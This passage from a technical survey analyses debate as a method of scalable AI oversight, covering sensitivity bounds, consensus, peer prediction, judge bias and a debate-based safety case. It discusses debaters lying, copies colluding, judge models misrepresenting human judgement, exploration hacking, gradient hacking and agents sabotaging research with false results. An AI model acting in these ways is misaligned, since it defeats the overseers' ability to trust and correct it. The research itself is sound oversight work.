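The weights can also reflect that some sub-claims matter more than others. Suppose the conclusion also requires that a certain data set be genuine. That sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself, so its weight has to be 1, and the total rises from 3.9 to 4.9. Bob would draw the data set about one time in five and one of the 66 papers otherwise. Under the robustness condition of Chen and colleagues, this argument would look extremely fragile, because changing one answer in a hundred can overturn it. Li and colleagues show that in an argument with a single level, robustness to changes in a fraction ε of the answers implies a sensitivity of at most 1/ε, but the data set example shows that the converse doesn't hold.

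### Why a wrong answer gets caught

The proof follows the error down through the levels. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let B be the set of sub-claims that she has labelled wrongly. Reversing the labels in B makes them all correct, and correct labels imply the correct answer, which is the opposite of hers. So B is a sensitive block, and its weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, since otherwise she would already have lost. Therefore

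P(Bob draws a sub-claim in B) = (sum of tᵢ over B) / (sum of all tᵢ) ≥ 1/ρ

If he does, Alice has to defend another wrong answer one level down, and the same reasoning applies again. After d levels, she faces the human judge with a wrong answer, or has already lost, with probability at least

(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ^(−d)

Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument well enough to see which errors would matter. He doesn't have to know which label is wrong, so Alice gains nothing by hiding a flaw where neither of them can find it.

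With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer after a single loss. About 191 runs give a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer. Each run needs one human judgement, of a claim at the bottom level, while an argument in which each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, over three levels, has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. But if the papers split 50 to 49 at every level, ρ is 50, and a 95% chance takes about 374,000 runs.

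The model treats human answers as correct by definition, and the figure of 191 depends on that assumption. If people misjudged 1% of the final claims at random, an honest Alice would go 191 runs without a loss only about 15% of the time. The judge would have to count losses instead of rejecting her after the first, and would need roughly 800 runs to separate honest from dishonest answers with similar confidence.

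### No protocol can do much better with a black box

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. They give the judge every advantage by merging her with an honest Bob into a single checker. The checker sees the whole argument, can choose each question for the human in light of earlier answers, and can talk to Alice as much as it likes. If every part of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and no two of the final claims put the same question to the human, a checker that errs with probability at most ε needs at least

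(1 − 2ε) ρ^d

human answers. For ρ = 4, three levels and a 5% chance of error, that is 58. The protocol's 191 is only a few times larger, and both numbers grow in proportion to ρ^d.

To see why, suppose the checker asks the human m questions about an argument whose conclusion is true. By an averaging argument, there is some set of final claims that would overturn the conclusion if the human's answers to all of them were different, but the checker has a probability of at most m/ρ^d of asking about any of them. Now imagine a second world where only those answers are different, which reverses the correct verdict. Unless the checker asks about one of the changed claims, it sees the same answers in both worlds and gives the same verdict. To be reliable in both, it has to ask enough questions that they are likely to include a changed claim.

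The bound applies to each argument individually, not only to the hardest ones. Alice may still be able to find a more stable argument for the same conclusion, and the protocol rewards her for doing so.

The second world in the proof is possible only because the model treats human judgement as a black box whose answers to different questions can be unrelated. Real judgements are more regular. Someone who thinks a study with twelve participants is too small will think the same of one with eleven. A protocol that relied on such regularities might need fewer human answers. The single-prover protocol of Chen and colleagues does this for low-degree polynomials, which are an extreme case, but human judgement doesn't have that form.

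Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption. They doubt that the algebraic methods behind Shamir's theorem will help, but they suggest looking for ways to exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their protocol does not use.

### Fixed strategies and strategies that adapt

The two protocols accept the same kind of argument but offer different guarantees.

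| | Prover–estimator debate | FBS debate |
|---|---|---|
| Honest Alice with a stable argument | Earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average | Always wins |
| Alice with wrong answers | Some Bob, suited to her, limits her average payoff | One fixed Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d per run |
| Where the guarantee holds | On average over questions | On every question |
| Solution concept | Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice leading | Dominant strategies |

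The difference matters because both debaters change during training. In prover–estimator debate, honesty is Alice's best strategy only against a Bob who has adapted to her. If she discovers a new kind of misleading argument, his probabilities may be wrong in a way that lets her earn more reward by lying until he adapts. She may then find another such argument, and training could keep repeating this cycle unless Bob learns much faster than Alice.

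In FBS debate, an honest Alice with a stable argument wins whatever Bob does, so no change in Bob can make lying a better strategy for her than honesty. Bob doesn't need to study Alice. In the formal game, he only solves a linear program and draws a sub-claim, which a short computer program could do. In general, the linear program can have a constraint for almost every subset of the sub-claims, so it becomes unmanageable when there are many sub-claims, but for simple rules such as a majority vote the solution is immediate.

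Even when honesty is dominant, the incentive to be honest can be weak. In a single run with ρ = 4 and three levels, Alice wins with probability 1 if she is honest and with probability up to 63/64 if she lies. A developer who wants a clearer signal has to run the protocol repeatedly. Bob's procedure is only approximately dominant. If he knew where the flaw was, he would do better by going straight to it, and this advantage disappears only when there are enough runs for sampling to succeed almost every time.

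An honest debater can even lose if the truth has no stable argument. Suppose that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim and the debate has one level. If Alice reports this accurately, Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive and she loses at once. If she falsely says that 66 support it, she passes the sensitivity check, and Bob draws one of the 16 false labels only 24% of the time. Her answer is correct in both cases, but she is more likely to win a single run by falsifying the evidence. With eleven runs, Bob would catch her 95% of the time, but the honest report would still lose. A developer could avoid this by letting Alice say that the evidence is too close to call.

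### Which real arguments are stable

Long proofs are not stable, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. If a claim depends on all q of its sub-claims being true, each sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself, so the sensitivity is q. Repeatedly splitting the proof in half doesn't help. A proof with 1,024 steps then has a sensitivity of only 2 at each level, but these multiply over ten levels to 2^10 = 1,024. The protocol does no better than picking steps at random. The contract with one bad clause in a thousand has the same problem.

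Conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence are better candidates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention empirical science and legal arguments, and suggest that people should distrust an argument that depends on every one of many imprecise judgements. Errors with a common cause needn't be a problem. If forty of the papers rely on the same faulty data, Bob is more likely to draw one of them, although the judge still has to recognise the fault.

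Software falls somewhere in between. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice supports a code change with enough tests that the case for it holds even if any one test is in doubt. This could work for the claim that the code usually behaves as intended, but not for the claim that it has no security holes, since a single hole would make that claim false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most questions divide neatly into those that depend on exact reasoning and those that depend on accumulated evidence. Debaters could then settle the mathematical parts with proofs that a program such as Lean can check, and use debate for the rest. But a single argument may well mix the two. For example, the conclusion of a social science paper may rest on dozens of studies and also on one line of code that merges the data.

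Someone also has to confirm that the sub-claims settle the claim. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily check this, and they allow the rules to reject any breakdown that is hard to verify. In the physics debates, dishonest debaters made claims that were each correct but misleading together, so Barnes and Christiano had to add a separate debate about whether the claims supported the answer.

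Stable arguments may also be hard to find for the questions that most need debate. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write down an argument that would show a layperson why. Both protocols remove the incentive to obfuscate, but they don't solve the original problem of distinguishing obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are long and fragile. As a result, if Alice knows the answer but has only a long and fragile argument for it, both protocols reject that argument.

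## Consensus and consistency as constraints

In most of these protocols, the judge checks a tiny part of Alice's argument and accepts the rest because her answers are consistent with each other or because Bob doesn't dispute them. Agreement appeals to designers because they can measure it without knowing the truth, but it is useful only if false answers produce less of it than true ones.

### Four kinds of agreement

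A debater is self-consistent if everything the debater has said is true in at least one possible world. Alice, for example, can't claim that there are seven primes below 16 while counting four below 8 and two from 8 to 15. She could count four and three instead, which add up to seven, but the true total is six. False claims can therefore be self-consistent, so prover–estimator debate needs a human judgement at its final step as well as rewards for consistency.

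Copies of a debater agree if their answer to a question doesn't depend on what else anyone has asked. If A(q, h) is Alice's answer to question q after a conversation h, the condition is

A(q, h) = A(q, h′) for all h and h′

or, for a model that answers partly at random, that the two answers differ with probability at most β. Cross-examination enforces this condition, but a false story that Alice settled on beforehand still passes, and so does a mistake that every copy makes.

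Two opponents, Alice and Bob, agree when Bob disputes none of Alice's claims. Their agreement rules out every error that Bob can find and would gain by reporting. An error survives if Bob can't find it, believes it himself, or does better by staying silent.

A group of n agents or judges reaches a consensus if at least a share t of them give the same answer:

(number who answer y) / n ≥ t, for some answer y

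A majority vote sets t just above one half, and unanimity sets it at 1. Such a threshold filters out mistakes that differ from one member to the next, but a mistake that most of the group makes will pass, and a correct answer that only a minority gives will fail. Carro and colleagues found that human judges did better by majority vote than individually, and they note that earlier experiments had hardly explored debates with several judges.

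### Adding a bound on disagreement

A designer could combine agreement with verification in a single optimisation problem. The version below is an illustration, not a formulation from the debate literature:

maximise E[R(π)]

subject to V(π) ≤ ε and D(π) ≤ β

Here π is the debaters' behaviour, R is the reward they receive from the judge, V is the share of questions on which a false answer passes the judge's check, and D is the share on which answers differ when they should agree. The table gives invented figures for three kinds of behaviour.

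| Behaviour | Expected reward | Verification error, V | Disagreement, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 0.80 | 1% | 8% |
| Improvised lies | 0.90 | 15% | 20% |
| An agreed stock answer | 0.85 | 4% | 0% |

Bounds of 5% on verification error and 10% on disagreement rule out the improvised lies, but the stock answer still earns more than honesty. Lowering the disagreement bound to 5% makes the problem worse, because honest debaters sometimes disagree about hard questions, while the stock answer never varies. Lowering the verification error bound to 2% rules out the stock answer too, leaving only honesty. A designer therefore can't make up for weak verification by demanding more agreement. Verification error is also harder to measure than disagreement, because measuring it requires some questions with known answers.

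The designer also controls π only through the rules, and the debaters settle into whatever behaviour those rules reward. The two bounds would therefore have to hold in every equilibrium, as must the success criterion of Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

*From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) describes a working system that uses both constraints. Two teams of AI agents each turn a problem stated in words into a program that finds the best solution. The system checks the programs by running them. Only if one fails to run or their values differ by more than a set tolerance do the teams debate, and they stop when both programs run and the values agree. But if both teams overlook the same requirement, the programs run, the values match and no debate starts.

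### Why agreement alone is uninformative

Suppose two debaters each earn 1 if their answers to a yes/no question match and 0 otherwise. They are in equilibrium if both tell the truth, if both always say "yes", or if both always say the opposite of the truth. Each debater earns the maximum in all three cases, and always saying "yes" takes the least work. The payoff can't favour the truth because it stays the same if both debaters swap "yes" and "no".

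Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, ran into this problem while trying to reconcile two ways of questioning one language model. A model may give one answer when asked a question directly and then rate that answer as incorrect when asked to assess it. In their game, a generator receives an instruction v to give either a correct or an incorrect answer, with equal probability. It picks an answer y, and a discriminator sees only y and guesses v. Both players earn 1 if the guess is right, so with strategies π_G and π_D each expects

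u = ½ Σ_v Σ_y π_G(y | v) · π_D(v | y)

Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born. The generator could say "Nairobi" when told to be correct and "Honolulu" when told to be incorrect, and the discriminator could interpret the answers accordingly. The discriminator would then always guess right, and neither player could do better.

Jacob and colleagues deal with this by penalizing each player for moving away from the model's initial probabilities. The penalty, which is subtracted from the player's payoff, is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The preference for Honolulu thus comes from the model's initial probabilities, and the game only makes its two sets of probabilities consistent. This helped when the two sets had different weaknesses. On a set of difficult school science questions, the accuracy of a small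 model, LLaMA-7B, rose from 47.3% to 58.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the method scored 39.9%, slightly below the 40.4% from simply asking the model to assess each option.

### Letting debaters concede

If Alice's argument has 1,000 claims and Bob concedes all but three, the judge needs to examine only those three. She can accept the conceded claims to the extent that Bob would have noticed a false one and gained by disputing it.

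Most debate experiments don't allow a debater to concede the main question, because they assign the sides. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a protocol that does. Two models that initially give different answers look for the crux of their disagreement, such as a disputed premise. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, for up to five turns. The exchange can end in a truth-consensus, where both have the right answer, in an agreement trap, where both have the wrong one, or in a disagreement collapse, where they still differ. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer, her accuracy is

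P(truth-consensus) + P(disagreement collapse) × q

where q is the probability that she picks the right side of an unresolved dispute. Ordinary debate with fixed sides always ends in an unresolved dispute, so everything depends on q, which is close to one half for a very weak judge.

The experiments used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models began with the right answer. Weak model judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with this protocol, 49.2% with debate, and 57.0% when they read two independent cases. For one pair of models, the protocol's advantage over debate disappeared with a stronger judge.

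However, the judge contributed almost nothing. The models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o mini, one of the judges, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, although more than a third of those answers were wrong. Always taking the stronger model's initial answer would have been right 64.6% of the time on average, slightly more often than using the protocol. Jiang and colleagues didn't train the models, and they assume that the models are sincerely looking for the truth. If training rewarded each model for getting its own answer accepted, persuading the other to concede would be an effective way to deceive a judge who accepts whatever they agree on.

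### Payoffs that are not zero-sum

In a zero-sum debate, conceding the main question means losing, so a debater who is wrong still has an incentive to keep arguing. Abram Demski proposed a different scoring rule in the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Factored cognition is the idea that people can settle hard questions by breaking them into easy ones, and Demski wanted a case for debate that doesn't depend on it. The essay instead assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation that shows a person what is wrong with it, and that every bad defeater has a defeater too.

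In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts, and the second concedes. The judge rates each statement as it comes, assuming nobody will refute it. If a statement seems to defeat the previous one, its speaker gains 1 point and the previous speaker loses 2. A speaker who concedes gets 0. Points accumulate, and the debate may end after any turn.

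Suppose Alice is considering a false but convincing objection that Bob is certain to refute if the debate continues. If the debate ends after her turn with probability p, she can expect

1 − 2(1 − p)

points, which is negative whenever p is below one half, so she does better to concede. If a defeat cost only 1 point, each exchange would be zero-sum and she could expect 1 − (1 − p) = p. She would then always try the false objection in the hope of having the last word.

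Kovařík had reached the opposite conclusion in an earlier essay. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but will keep quiet if it makes both sides lose. Kovařík argued more generally that when debaters have a combined payoff they could lose, they may have reason to overlook each other's flaws.

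Demski saw two further advantages in the new rule. Each statement's score depends only on the judge's reaction and the next statement, so training wouldn't need to reward long-term manoeuvring. Both debaters could also be honest at once, so a developer could punish any lie she detected without making the game unplayable for one side.

Rohin Shah objected in the comments that standard scoring at the end of the debate already makes honesty an equilibrium under Demski's assumptions, because a dishonest debater may keep defending an argument without winning it. If honest arguments eventually reach a point with no convincing false reply, the honest side gets the last word.

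The penalty of 2 points can also protect liars. If a refutation has a probability r of being convincingly refuted in turn, it earns the debater who makes it 1 − 2r points on average. Once r exceeds one half, Bob scores better by staying silent, even if his refutation is true. The first speaker can then lie and Bob will concede. Shah considered this worse than what happens in a zero-sum debate.

Shah's most general objection applies if every argument, including every honest one, has a convincing defeater. Nothing in the game then distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones for the debaters, so no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium.

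Demski conceded that non-zero-sum payoffs would help, at best, only under strange assumptions that seemed to doom debate anyway, and added a note to the essay saying so. Shah, who had first argued that Demski's assumptions implied factored cognition, conceded that they did not. Demski still thought that false defeaters might exist for everything but be harder to find than true ones, in which case training would favour honesty in practice. This would not guarantee honesty in equilibrium, and Demski acknowledged that it would be hard to become confident that training would work this way.

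### Collusion and shared errors

Each successful refutation in Demski's game lowers the debaters' combined score by one point, so debaters that wanted to maximise that score would never refute anything. Demski responded by comparing the game to a prisoner's dilemma, in which players trained only on their immediate reward learn to betray each other. In a zero-sum game the combined score is fixed, so debaters cannot raise it by colluding. Both kinds of game are still vulnerable to debaters that care about something besides winning, for instance if both want the judge to accept the same falsehood.

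Copies of one model could collude without communicating, because each can predict the other by considering what it would do itself. Even without collusion, if Bob learned the same mistake as Alice, he will sincerely concede a false claim, and changing his payoff won't help because he doesn't know there is an error to report.

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, measures what a second model adds. If the better model can reach a score K alone, and the other's extra knowledge is worth η, the advantage of debate is

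√(K² + η²) − K

With K = 0.8, the advantage is 0.006 when η is 0.1 and 0.2 when η is 0.6. When two models know the same things, η is 0 and debate has no advantage. Young also shows that when the best answer requires knowledge from both models, sufficiently strong incentives to win stop them from contributing what they know.

The formula assumes that the score already measures what people want, and that debate pools everything the two models know. It therefore leaves out the main purpose of debate, pointing out flaws that the judge would otherwise miss. A copy can still do that, as the training runs in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* showed. Young's result applies better to errors that neither copy can recognise.

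A penalty on disagreement doesn't correct shared errors either. Bergemann and colleagues study two biased agents who both see the right action θ, and they warn that penalising disagreement might lead the agents to choose the same fixed action. Suppose Alice prefers θ + 0.3 and Bob prefers θ − 0.3, and each one's loss is the squared distance between the action they choose and the one they prefer. Adding a penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference between their actions brings them to θ + 0.03 and θ − 0.03. But if both prefer θ + 0.3, both choose it and pay no penalty, so their error is unchanged. Bergemann and colleagues' general scheme can handle biases of unequal size, but only if the biases are in opposite directions and the designer knows how one depends on the other.

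To calculate the effect on the value of agreement, suppose two debaters are each right on 80% of yes/no questions, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Both are right with probability 0.64 + 0.16ρ, and both are wrong with probability 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The last column uses a formula from *TRACE* (2026), which treats a panel of n agents as equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.

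| Correlation of errors | The two agree | Agreed answer is right | A panel of three is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 74% | 90% | 2.1 |
| 0.77 | 93% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 1.0 |

As the correlation rises, the debaters agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. At a correlation of 0.77, a judge who wrongly assumed independence would expect 6% of agreed answers to be wrong, when 18% actually would be.

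The correlation of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters. Forecast errors differ somewhat from wrong answers to yes/no questions, so the comparison is rough. At a correlation of 0.77, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones.

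Using different models helps less than one might hope because their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions with three wrong options, where two models that are both wrong would choose the same option a third of the time by chance. When both were wrong, one pair of related Llama models chose the same option 97% of the time. Errors matched more often between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. They also matched more often between more accurate models, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

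### Debates that end in a vote

Researchers also use the name "multi-agent debate" for a method with no judge and no winner. In the version that *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) formalises, several copies of a model answer a question independently. In each later round, every copy sees all the answers from the previous round and revises its own. The most common answer after the last round becomes the final answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) surveys many variants, which combine the answers by voting, scoring, averaging or negotiating a consensus. A judge evaluates the arguments in only about 13% of them.

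Most of the improvement that others had attributed to debate seems to come from the vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) compared the full method with a majority vote among agents that never communicated. Voting alone raised one small model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9% and another's from 62.0% to 72.4%.

*HCP-MAD* (2026) reports that a more elaborate design scored 54.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 52.5% for a simple vote. If the test used the usual set of 198 questions, the difference is three questions.

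Majority voting fails when most voters are wrong. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), 39% of 1,754 debates among three agents ended in a two-to-one split. Majority voting was right 74.3% of the time, and a method that recognised every correct minority would have reached 84.3%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but counting votes couldn't identify which one. Adversarial debate would give that model a chance to persuade a judge, though it could still lose if its opponents' shared mistake seemed more convincing.

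### Scoring debaters against their peers

Peer prediction is a method from economics for rewarding honest reports that nobody can check. It pays people for answers that help predict what others will say, rather than for saying the same thing as others.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. An expert, which can be a very small model, estimates the probability of one model's answer A_t before and after seeing another model's answer A_s. The model that gave A_s earns

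log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t)

If a model's answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, the model earns about 0.47. A model that answers "yes" to every question gives the expert no information and earns 0.

Qiu and colleagues prove that when all the models and experts share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. With different priors, an approximate version holds if there are enough participants and experts. Honesty isn't the only equilibrium, though, because if all the models swapped "yes" and "no" and the experts adjusted, everyone would get the same reward as before.

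Qiu and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive and trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Models acting as ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scoring still worked at size ratios above 100. But honesty here means reporting what a model believes, so peer scoring would also reward a misconception that all the models share.

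Bergemann and colleagues use peer scores to control what agents do as well as what they report. In their example, the state of the world is 1 or 0 with equal probability. In state 1, two agents both see the signal H. In state 0, one of them, chosen at random, sees L and the other sees H. The human wants both to take the action that matches the state, but each agent always prefers action 1. The agents report their signals, and the rules tell them to take action 1 only if both report H. The rewards cancel their preference for action 1 and punish disobedience, and each agent also receives a score:

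| Agent's report | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

An agent who sees L knows that the other agent saw H, and earns 1 by reporting L or 7/9 by lying. An agent who sees H believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other also saw H, and expects 5/9 from telling the truth and 1/3 from lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the human always gets the right actions. The highest score goes to an agent whose report differs from the other's.

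The same table also has an uninformative equilibrium. If one agent always reports H and the other always reports L, neither gains by changing, and both always take action 0, which is right only half the time. The agent who always reports L earns 1, compared with an average of 2/3 under honest reporting.

The general theorem of Bergemann and colleagues requires agents of different types to have different beliefs about their peers. If they do, large enough rewards can make it an equilibrium for the agents to follow any rule they can carry out. But if an honest model and a deceptive one expect the same answers from others, the score can't be used to distinguish them.

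The theorem also assumes a finite number of types. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) shows that when types vary continuously, the score an agent loses through a small lie shrinks with the square of the lie's size. Suppose a lie of size x gains the agent x and lowers its score by 10x². The agent then benefits from any lie smaller than 0.1. Multiplying the score by ten lowers that limit to 0.01, but no finite multiplier lowers it to zero.

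## Differences between the formal game and real debate training

Peer scores leave agents with a motive to tell small lies even in a model where everyone understands the rules and responds to them perfectly. Conditions in real debate training will be worse, because judges make systematic mistakes and debaters may stop improving before they reach the theoretical equilibrium.

### Judges whose mistakes follow a pattern

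Doubly-efficient debate treats human answers as correct by definition, but for debate to make an AI system safe, those answers also have to match the facts often enough. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a company would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent honest, and they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts.

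Random errors by the judge are less worrying than systematic ones, because random errors average out over many debates. A judge who picks the wrong side at random in 20% of debates may therefore be better for training than one who is wrong in only 2% but always wrong about one recognisable kind of claim.

Debaters can also steer the debate towards questions that people get wrong. Suppose people misjudge 1% of the final questions, and a dishonest Alice can choose among 300 arguments that each end in a different question. If the errors are unrelated, there is a 95% chance that at least one of these arguments wins. Letting Bob pick the disputed sub-claim takes this choice away from Alice, but then Bob can look for a true sub-claim that people will wrongly reject.

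A biased prior, a mistaken belief the judge holds before the debate, causes a different kind of error. In the example of independent evidence for and against X, all the arguments together add 1.8 to the judge's log-odds. A judge who starts at a probability of 0.50 ends at 0.86, the correct answer, but a judge who starts at 0.10 ends at 0.40. Both debaters then do best by answering 0.40, because their payoffs depend on the judge's final belief. More evidence would outweigh the bias, but the example has no further evidence to present.

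Buhl and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers can restrict the agent to questions about AI research, where moral and emotional bias probably matters less, although faulty reasoning remains. They can compare human judgements with known answers in fields such as maths, but the results may not carry over to fields without known answers. They could also give judges better tools, or let debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong. Blocking would need a safeguard, since a debater could also block questions that it expects to lose.

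Recent evidence on how well people and models judge research suggests that the problem is serious. The specialists in *DeepFact* often misjudged claims from their own fields until AI agents raised objections backed by evidence. Debate also gave a model judge little or no help in finding sabotaged AI safety projects.

In most training debates, a model will stand in for the human judge. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for two bounds, one on how often people are systematically wrong and one on how often the model systematically departs from what people would say. If the bounds are 3% and 2%, the model is wrong at most 5% of the time. For the second bound, they worry most that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. A developer could test whether the model is able to do this, but they doubt that such tests will be reassuring once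 judge models are capable enough.

### Persuasion by stronger systems

Debaters can cause errors in judgement as well as exploit existing ones. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) describes four experiments comprising 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than human experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win a £1,000 bonus. The AI systems also raised substantially more money for charity than professional canvassers did.

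The researchers attribute the advantage mainly to how much information an AI system can deliver quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. This fits the maths debates, where Bob won almost every time until the researchers limited the length of his critiques. A word limit may therefore stop a debater from winning through volume, as well as keep the judge from getting bored, but it makes subtle points harder to explain.

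The psychologist Tom Stafford, whom Techdirt quotes, finds the result encouraging because if an AI system persuades people by giving them more facts, what it can persuade them of depends on what someone can reasonably claim about reality. Supporters of debate hope for the same thing. However, the experiments measured how much people's opinions and donations changed, not whether their opinions became more accurate. Even a large selection of accurate facts can mislead. An equally well-informed opponent could point that out, but comparing AI persuaders with human ones doesn't test whether judges would then get the right answer.

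### Questions without an agreed answer

Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements. The theorem for doubly-efficient debate with varying human answers also excludes many contested questions, though less obviously, because it requires the procedure M to output yes with a probability above 2/3 if the claim is true and below 1/3 if it is false.

Suppose M asks a randomly chosen person whether a hiring rule is fair. If 80% of people would say yes, the claim counts as true. If 55% would, the claim counts as neither true nor false, so the theorem doesn't apply.

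A designer could have M ask 1,000 people and report the majority view. If 55% of people are in favour, M would then output yes more than 99% of the time. But near an even split, a small change in people's answers would have a large effect on the result. The sensitivity K rises from about 1 to about 25, and because the number of human answers the protocol needs grows with K², that number rises more than 600-fold.

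Rewarding debaters for predicting what most people think is fair also changes the question, since a minority could reasonably deny that majority opinion settles whether the rule is fair. Developers could avoid this problem by leaving out questions of value, but these are among the tasks without labels for which they hoped to use debate.

### Training that stops short of the equilibrium

Suppose the judge is good enough and honesty wins in every equilibrium. The debaters still have to reach one. Buhl and colleagues break this requirement into three parts:

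- There are models of realistic size that play an approximate equilibrium.
- Training has converged, so that small changes no longer earn either debater more.
- The point it has converged to is an equilibrium of the whole game, where large changes wouldn't help either.

A proof could establish the first part, and a developer can support the second by observing that rewards have levelled off. The third part is much harder. Buhl and colleagues note that a computer can quickly find the equilibrium of a leader-and-follower game small enough to write as a table. They call this weak evidence, because debates between language models can't be written as a table. A model may also know something through intuition learned from many examples, and turning that intuition into an explicit argument might take a very large tree of claims.

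Training can converge on the wrong strategy. Suppose honest arguments would win more often, but the model produces the right kind of argument only once in a million debates. In 100,000 training debates, there is a 90% chance that it never produces one. Training can't reinforce behaviour that doesn't occur, so the reward levels off and training looks finished.

More varied training might fix an accidental gap like this. But a capable model could also avoid certain arguments on purpose so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a debater that leaves out good counterarguments it doesn't want people to know about. The usual theorems don't cover this case because they assume that each debater plays to win, and this one gives up wins to keep the counterarguments hidden.

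Their safety argument therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up much higher rewards. Nobody yet knows how to obtain one. They have several ideas:

- A trusted model could write many arguments for the same question. If its best attempts do much better than the trained model, then training has missed something.
- Another model could learn to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
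- The developer could hold Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she wasn't holding back.
- Researchers could examine the model's weights for signs that some additional training data would have an unusually large effect.

Buhl and colleagues are optimistic partly because the guarantee concerns reward. They can ask whether a model could have scored higher without defining scheming or reading the model's intentions. But they add that exploration is much more useful if the reward is right. If the judge is flawed, a model that explores thoroughly will find the flaws sooner, as the critic did when it learned to invent quotations.

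They also mention gradient hacking, in which a model uses its knowledge of the training process to manipulate how training changes it. They set this aside by assuming the system isn't extremely superhuman. Training could also get stuck for ordinary technical reasons, and they have no good evidence against that.

### The debate-based safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues set theirs in an AI company that uses an agent for its own research. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, such as how to improve a method for removing knowledge from a model. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. A separate copy of the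 agent discusses research ideas with staff but can't run code.

The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. To argue that it won't, a developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
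4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The developer can't support the second claim by checking answers, because the agent is useful mainly for questions whose answers nobody can check. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an ideal procedure, M, that would expand every possible argument and counterargument and have a human judge rule on every branch. Ten moves with five options each produce almost ten million branches, which makes M impractical to run. A debate is supposed to reach the same result by following one branch.

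This divides the second claim into two parts. The debate has to give the same answers as M, apart from small disturbances, and M has to give true answers despite those disturbances. Obfuscated arguments threaten the first part, because M would expose the flaw in such an argument and a real debate might not. To deal with them, Buhl and colleagues rely on prover–estimator debate, which requires arguments to be stable. If an argument isn't stable, they expect the protocol to give no answer, which is safe but doesn't help the developer.

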